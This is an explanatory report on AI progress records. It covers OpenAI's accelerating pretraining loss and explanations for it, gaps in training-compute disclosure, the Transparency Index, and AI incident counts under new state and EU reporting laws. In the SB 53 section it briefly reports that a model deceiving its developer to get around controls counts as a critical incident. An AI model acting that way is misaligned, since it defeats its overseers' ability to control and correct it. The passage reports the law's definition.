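| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the record. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to a breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

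The steep segment covers only about nine months and a handful of models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. The old slope is so small that slight changes in it change the speed-up a lot. With a recent slope of 0.156, an old slope of 0.039 gives a speed-up of four times, and an old slope of 0.016 gives about ten.

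The old pace was not steady either, since the figure of 0.022 averages one quick fall and a long flat stretch. Loss fell by 0.073 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as METR's first line falls from late 2022 to February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart, and that loss began improving again with GPT-5.3.

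Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown in 2026, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note. These laws are formulas that researchers have fitted to many training runs, typically of the form

L = E + A/C^α,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is a floor set by how unpredictable the text is. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For example, with a floor of 0.5, a starting loss of 0.9, an α of 0.05 and compute growing fourfold a year, loss would fall by 0.027 in the first year, 0.025 in the second and 0.023 in the third.

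### Could the measurement have changed?

The way loss is recorded can change even when the dataset is fixed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.961 instead of 0.913. Making up that difference would take more than two years of progress at the old slope.

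This could make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were, and so exaggerate the break. It could not have caused the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Ord also objects that OpenAI tests on code, which developers have emphasised more in recent training. A model that has seen more code should predict code better even if its predictions of other text have not improved.

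In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured perplexity for the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models, using code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly and predicted ECI scores about equally well. Ord's objection therefore looks less serious, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than these developers did.

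### More compute, better methods or a backlog

Loss depends on effective compute, which Cotra defines as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Over a short stretch of the curve, each doubling of effective compute lowers loss by roughly the same amount. Effective compute must therefore double 7.1 times as often for loss to fall 7.1 times as fast.

The implication depends on how fast effective compute grew before 2026. If it had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 4^7.1, or about 19,000, each year, which is hard to believe. If OpenAI had increased the effective compute of its base models only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be 1.5^7.1, or about 18-fold a year. That is roughly a ninefold increase over nine months, which a much larger training run and some better methods could plausibly produce.

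gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that something like the second case happened, and calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint.

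gw also estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more increase in scale.

Two other facts support the idea of a backlog. First, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* explains that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, "not smarter", so the flat stretch partly reflects what OpenAI chose to build. Second, OpenAI had already reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 more than a year earlier with GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025. On a frontier record, part of the improvement would move from 2026 to 2025, and the break would be smaller.

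Better algorithms are harder to assess separately, because some of them work only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Going from the small run to the large one multiplies compute by 100,000 but effective compute by about 364,000, without any new discovery. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such techniques may account for much of the measured efficiency gain, and that better data may account for most software progress. A company that resumed scaling after two years would benefit from all of these together.

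Of the possible explanations, AI-assisted research would have the largest consequences, because better models could speed up the research that produces their successors. According to 自由時報, Pachocki expects that AI could bring a series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, but he attributes OpenAI's 2026 progress mainly to long-running research and compute, and less to automation. The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause of the first improvements. If a large run takes three to four months, OpenAI must have settled most of the design of its March 2026 model by late 2025, when AI could do less of the research.

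Even detailed internal data might leave the share due to AI uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling the pace of progress would require labour to become 3.5 times as productive if research compute stayed the same, but only twice as productive if research compute also doubled. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, so the two increases tend to happen together. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this would reduce AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

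The backlog explanation is currently the best supported explanation of OpenAI's record. It accounts for both the flat stretch and the fall, and it matches what Brockman and Pachocki have said. But it is reconstructed from public remarks, and it does not rule out that AI contributed increasingly to the later models.

### What the next models could show

A backlog can run out, so the explanations lead to very different forecasts. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.152, an average of 0.041 a year. If OpenAI has mostly been catching up, this average is a better guide to the next few years than either of METR's slopes. Pachocki guesses that models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 may have important new abilities. The table projects loss at each rate, starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

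| Pace | Loss reaches 0.70 | Loss reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.041 a year (average since GPT-4) | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| 0.022 a year (before February 2026) | August 2029 | July 2030 |

The unreleased model provides an early test. Its loss of 0.732 is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. A drop of that size takes about two months at the steep pace, eight and a half months at the average pace and 16 months at the old pace. If OpenAI released the model in January 2027, it would be on the steep line. The comparison has to use its release date, as it does for the older models.

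More data from OpenAI could separate the causes sooner. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If recent models lie on the same curve as older ones, larger runs explain the fall, but if they lie below it, better methods or data must have contributed. Repeated measurements of the compute needed to reach a given loss would then show whether those improvements came steadily over two years or sped up in 2026. To separate the effects of scale and method, OpenAI would need to train models of several sizes with both old and new recipes, including some close in size to its largest models.

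With those results, outsiders could distinguish a backlog from a real increase in the pace of research. To identify AI's part in such an increase, they would also need figures for research compute, staff and the work AI did. Comparing teams might help if some adopted AI agents earlier than others while their compute stayed about the same.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI published its own. According to METR, as summarised by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different datasets,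 so their loss levels are not comparable.

Anthropic's smaller break fits the backlog explanation, since a company that had not paused its pretraining progress would have less to catch up on. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. A cause common to both companies, such as larger computing clusters or more help from AI, may have added to the fall at both.

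Kaplan published the curve in response to a proposal from Pachocki, who wants companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan finds loss useful in research for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to relying on it for limits, mainly because it misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on measures such as the ECI while barely changing loss.

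At a fixed perplexity, the ECI scores of Ivanov's open-weight models rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the frontier of open-weight reasoning models. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, a capabilities forecast based only on loss would leave out about half of the yearly gain.

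Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game a limit based on loss, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other. If companies adopted a loss limit, forecasters would have to trust later loss figures less, since a flat record could mean either slower progress or a change in how companies trained and tested their models.

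### Why the capability indices show no break

Better prediction should make models more capable, so METR expected to find a similar break in capability measures. Neither the ECI nor the MCI, METR's own capability index, has one in early 2026. The ECI frontier rose unusually quickly after June, but this rise began several months after the break in loss and has not lasted long enough to establish a new trend.

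On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem at greater length. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they include gains from this skill as well as from lower loss. The researchers add that the balance between these two sources of gains has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

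Suppose a hypothetical index rises 14 points a year, with 1 point coming from falling loss and 13 from better use of output tokens. If loss starts falling seven times as fast, it contributes 7 points a year, and the index keeps its old pace only if the contribution from output tokens drops from 13 to 7 at the same time. This could happen if OpenAI moved people and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that it did.

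The break might also be too small to see yet. If the contribution from output tokens stayed at 13 points in the same example, the index would rise 20 points a year and be 4.5 points above its old trend after nine months. This difference could easily go unnoticed, because Epoch's 90% interval for a new frontier model's score is about 10 points wide. Testers could check METR's explanation by giving old and new models the same low limit on output tokens. With less room for long reasoning, the scores should follow loss more closely and show more of a break in 2026.

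In 2024, the ECI frontier began rising faster when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat. The 2026 change appeared in loss but not in the indices, so a forecaster would have had to follow both to notice both changes.

### A break that outsiders could not see

The breakpoint METR found was about nine months before OpenAI published the data. During that time, outsiders had Brockman's remarks about Spud and the scores of finished models, but no loss figures to calculate a trend from. METR published its analysis two days after OpenAI's post, so almost all of the delay in finding the break came from the lack of data.

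Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Other companies have the same reason to keep such records private. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had no inside information but strongly suspects that METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic contained loss figures. An unbroken public record is therefore weak evidence that development inside the companies has continued as before.

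Voluntary disclosure can also bias which records forecasters see. A company may be more willing to publish a series after a striking change, or may stop when the results become embarrassing or commercially sensitive. Forecasters who used such records to estimate how often breaks occur could get the rate badly wrong. Companies would reduce this problem by committing to publish on fixed dates, using the same dataset.

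Earlier publication would have helped forecasters notice the break but probably not predict it. Even with OpenAI's full record up to the end of 2025, a forecaster extending METR's old slope would have expected a loss of about 0.86 by November 2026. The loss actually fell to 0.761, a drop about six times as large as the forecast drop. With regular updates, forecasters would have seen much of that error by the summer, in time to correct their forecasts for the rest of the year.

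## Training compute before and after companies stopped publishing it

OpenAI's loss record would be easier to interpret if outsiders knew how much compute went into each model. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted all three. The record of training compute goes back to the 1950s, but its most recent years consist mostly of outside estimates and gaps.

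These gaps matter because how long progress can last depends on its source. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) explains that chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, which could slow the growth of compute. Better training methods do not face the same physical limits.

### Three eras and many slopes

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems and divided their history into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, about as fast as computer chips improved. It then doubled about every six months as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the main approach. Starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, companies trained a separate group of models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as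 others of the time, and compute in this group doubled about every ten months.

The change around 2010 is well supported. The 95% intervals for the doubling time are 17 to 29 months before it and 4 to 9 months after, and starting the new era in 2012 instead hardly changes the result. The third era is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, so they sorted the models by training compute, the same quantity whose growth they were measuring. The group had only 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

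Separating the groups helps explain an earlier disagreement. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found a doubling time of 3.4 months in 15 systems. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had since stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues argue that both analyses drew a single trend through two groups. The level of compute jumped when the large models arrived, which made growth look very fast in the years that included the jump and very slow just after.

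In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. The table shows how much the result depends on which models and years an analyst includes. The first three rows come from Sevilla and colleagues and the rest from Epoch AI.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All milestone models | 1952–2010 | 1.5x | 21 months |
| Milestone models without the largest | 2010–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
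| Largest models only | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 3.3x | 7.0 months |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0x | 5.2 months |

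Over three years, growth of 3.3x a year multiplies compute by 36, and growth of 9.5x multiplies it by 857. Language models grew so fast partly because they started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020.

Whether the trend has a break also depends on which models are included. For all notable models, BIC favoured a single exponential trend. For the ten largest, it strongly favoured a slowdown around 2018, even without two AlphaGo systems that used unusually large amounts of compute to generate practice games. With those systems included, allowing a jump at the break as well as a new slope raises the estimate of recent growth from 3.3x to 4.4x. Epoch AI found that using the five, ten or fifteen largest models makes little difference.

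Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the newest estimate of growth in training compute, 5x a year since 2020 for the five largest language models, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

Past growth was a reasonable guide to GPT-4's training compute. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found that training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest. Extending GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations at these rates gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ for March 2023. Epoch's figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, is within that range, but it is an estimate, and the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom.

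### GPT-5 and the meaning of training compute

These records count only the operations in a model's final training run. Sevilla and colleagues left out the trial runs that developers use to choose settings, because papers often did not report them. The final run was mostly pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

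Reasoning models changed that balance. Epoch roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue that trend. According to Epoch, OpenAI used less because it gained more from extra post-training than from extra pretraining. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 on the same scale would have taken more experiments,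 data and time than OpenAI could manage while competitors were gaining on it.

OpenAI's total use of compute kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or running models for users. A forecaster who tracked final runs would have seen a decline in a year when the company's research compute probably grew substantially.

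The largest models also stopped being reliably the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6x a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 5x a year over the same period, but some of these models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors. A forecaster predicting capabilities from compute has to choose between these two series.

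Epoch expected the best models to return to the old trend because post-training compute could not grow faster than total compute for long. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders cannot check the prediction without a figure for its training compute.

Even a published figure for training compute would need a definition of what it includes. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the large model's compute. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, and that compute does not count as training.

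### Estimating what companies do not publish

An outsider can estimate training compute by counting the arithmetic. A typical language model needs about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

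One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves 40% of that speed. The total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Sevilla and colleagues compared different methods of estimating training compute on a few papers and judged that most estimates were accurate to within a factor of two. Independent errors largely average out over a long trend, but they can distort the growth measured in a single year. If compute actually grows fivefold in a year, and the estimates for the start and end of that year can each be off by a factor of two, the measured growth can be anywhere from 1.25x to 20x.

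Companies now often withhold the inputs for both methods. Bachler reports that Epoch's indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. If two models were released five years apart and the estimate for the later one was off by a factor of 30, true growth of 5x a year could look like anything from 2.5x to 9.9x a year.

Many models have no compute estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the models in the main public dataset are missing from its compute chart, and that most of those are frontier models. On a separate timeline of leading models, no compute figure comes directly from a developer, and almost every model from the past year lacks even a rough estimate. The gaps also affect counts of large models. Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models above 10²³ operations could easily be four times its projection.

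In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute had kept growing 5x a year, there would have been a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by then. The hardware for one probably exists. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data center has capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which would supply roughly 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed. But this doesn't show that anyone used that capacity for a single run, so the apparent pause could be a change in the process or only in how it is recorded.

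Analysts could estimate the missing compute figures from benchmark scores. They would have to assume how much performance a given amount of compute produces, so they could not use the completed record to test that assumption.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, whereas growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would give about 7 × 10²⁷ by November 2026. The statement suggests that many strong models used far less compute than the trend for the largest runs implies. It does not show that the trend has ended, since "most" could leave out Anthropic's largest models.

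### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly record of how much major AI developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score the developers on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, compute, testing and use. The table draws on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of information | Indicators |
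|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Public information that the researchers collected | Original |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Reports from the companies | Original |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own collection for six | Revised |

The researchers changed their method in every edition. In 2024 they began asking companies for reports, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Disclosure improved largely because of these requests. For 2025 the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter, a change Stanford HAI advises readers to consider when comparing the scores.

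The mix of companies changed too. The 2025 edition included four companies for the first time, and all of them scored low, with 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Some evidence for a real decline does not depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

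### How selective disclosure lowers a growth rate

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute seemed to grow more slowly for their largest models than for the rest, and suggested undisclosed models as one possible reason. In an invented example of how this could happen, the largest training run grows exactly fivefold every year, and developers also train a smaller model each year with a tenth of the compute. Through 2022, they publish figures for the largest run. In one version, they publish figures only for the smaller models from 2023 on. In another, they keep every run above 25 units of compute secret, and the largest run they disclose each year uses exactly 25 units.

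| Year | Largest run | Smaller models only from 2023 | Nothing above 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2023 | 125 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 2024 | 625 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 2025 | 3,125 | 312.5 | 25 |
| Fitted growth per year | 5.0x | 2.8x | 1.8x |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of training compute gives growth of 2.8x or 1.8x a year, although compute for both the largest runs and the smaller models always grew at least 5x a year.

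An analyst could correct the first of these records by allowing for a jump in level at the start of 2023, since growth is 5x on both sides of it. The record with a secrecy limit is harder to correct because it looks exactly like a real halt in growth. To find the mistake, the analyst would need outside evidence, such as a company's spending or the size of its data centers.

Compute figures are missing mainly for frontier models, so a trend fitted to the models with known compute probably understates recent growth in frontier compute. Random gaps would make the fitted slope less precise but would not bias it. Outside estimates of the missing figures reduce the bias only if their own errors do not grow in one direction over time.

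### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes this threshold. They must also document the compute they used and show regulators the records on request. The Act requires a public summary of the training data but no public compute figure. Ritchie notes that companies already have to know these numbers for regulatory reporting, but that only a handful of regulators see them.

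California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They mainly require safety frameworks and incident reports, and developers can comply without publishing how much compute a model used. If the statement about Claude is right, many leading models may also be below the threshold.

At best, the public learns whether a model is above or below a threshold, which is no longer useful once every large run is far above it. Regulators could still make thresholds useful by publishing the date when any developer first passed each power of ten in training compute. If the largest run grew 5x a year, these dates would be about 17 months apart, so a gap of three years would be a clear sign of slower growth.

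The laws also define compute differently. The EU Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic training data, while California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The same model could therefore have a different correct total under each law. Regulators would need to agree on one definition, and on separate figures for each stage of training, before their data could extend the old record.

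Outsiders can currently learn more from financial disclosures. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Epoch estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year. If the companies' performance per dollar rose at the same rate, total compute grew about 6x a year at Anthropic and 4.5x at OpenAI.

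Spending figures combine final training runs, experiments and customer use, so they cannot replace a record of individual models. A regular breakdown would help separate these uses. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that frontier companies report how they allocate their compute, and includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. To show growth rates, companies would have to publish total compute as well as percentages, because a use with a constant share grows as fast as the total.

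## Counts of AI incidents under changing reporting rules

Gaps in the record of training compute make recent growth look too slow, whereas records of AI incidents tend to overstate growth, because the count rises whenever journalists, regulators or companies start looking harder. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index reported 233 incidents for 2024. According to Globaia, the 2026 edition reports 362 for 2025. Reading this as a 55% increase in harm means assuming that the same share of incidents reached the record in both years.

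### The main public counts

The AI Index takes its totals from the AI Incident Database, so the two counts are not independent. TIME describes the database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth, 2026). It covers cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm (Our World in Data, 2026). The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022, then rose by about 50% a year until 2024. The total for the first ten months of 2025 was higher than for all of 2024.

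Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's figures for past years keep changing. The 55% increase compares totals from two editions of the AI Index, published a year apart. If editors had added enough 2024 cases between editions to raise that year's total by 10%, the increase using only the later edition's totals would be 41%.

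Many incidents enter the database months or years after they happen. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Of the first 122 on the list, only 41 had happened in those three months and 47 had happened before 2026. One of these older incidents was the reported failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people in February 2023.

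The number of additions also depends on what the editors choose to research. They added 108 incidents from November to January, according to Atherton's earlier roundup, and the numbering implies 109 from February to April. Of the 39 extra incidents in the next three months, 15 can be attributed to Kosovo, where Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the election and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

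The OECD runs a more automated count. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that draws on more than 150,000 news articles a day. The system counts both incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD reports around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year. Either figure is at least ten times the AI Index total.

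In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models. It has been reclassifying older cases with the new method, so a forecaster who downloaded the series before and after this work could find different increases for the same years. The system also adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that it is likely to treat later articles as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news for months can raise the count several times.

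### Use, harm and recording

A simple formula separates the reasons why a count can change:

expected count = U × r × p.

U is the amount of AI use (the exposure), r is the number of incidents per use, and p is the probability that an incident enters the record. In the following invented example, U doubles, r halves, and p rises from 10% to 30%.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
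| Uses | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 | × 1 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 30% | × 3 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 | × 3 |

The count triples although the number of incidents stays the same and AI becomes safer per use. An analog-year forecast based on this increase would predict 900 recorded incidents in the third year. If use doubled and the risk halved again, but the recorded share stayed at 30%, 300 would be recorded. Perfect recording would give 1,000. Better recording can raise a count for a few years, but the recorded share cannot go above 100%.

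The same arithmetic shows that the AI Index totals are a poor measure of safety. The count rose by 55% in 2025. If AI use doubled that year and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22%. If the recorded share also rose by half, they fell by 48%. If neither use nor the recorded share changed, they rose by 55%.

*AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their rate relative to all AI-related news events is stable. More news about AI could therefore account for the whole increase. But news events also include product launches and investments, so they are a poor measure of how much AI is used. If AI use grew faster than AI news, the risk per use could have fallen even though incidents' share of the news stayed stable.

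The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares the shares of coverage that go to 14 themes, such as privacy and cyberattacks, rather than using the total. If press attention doubles for every theme, the shares stay the same. But they can't show whether harm increased overall, and one theme's share can fall just because another theme grew.

### Who must report, and when

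Until recently, public counts of AI incidents depended almost entirely on press reports. New laws in three US states and the European Union require some developers to report incidents to the authorities. The table combines a comparison by METR (2026) with the texts of the laws.

| Law | Recipient of reports | Usual deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
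| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

All three state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around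 controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Most of the incidents in the public database would not meet this definition. The 148 additions from May to July include 27 scams and impersonations, 25 political influence operations and 19 failures in legal, journalistic and other formal records. Developers also do not have to report incidents involving models below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although California encourages them to.

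New York's different trigger affects a yearly count more than its shorter deadline does. If reports arrived 12 days sooner on average, the first year would gain about 3% more reports, and later years would gain none. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while New York's can start as soon as a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. New York may therefore receive reports of suspected incidents that later prove not to qualify.

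The EU's dates are more complicated because the AI Act contains two reporting duties. The one in the table applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) records that the Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025. Developers can comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

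Article 73 contains the other duty, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The European Commission expected this duty to start in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which delays much of the law on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and policing. Other high-risk systems follow in 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

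The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that any remaining provisions the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before December 2027. A forecaster who dated the rule change to August 2026 would expect a jump in reports more than a year too early.

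### What the public will see

The new state reports will not go directly into the public databases. California exempts them from its public records law. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a similar exemption, as does Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill that the governor signed in July 2026. Each state will instead publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. According to the state's own schedule, California's is due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due in January 2028, and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

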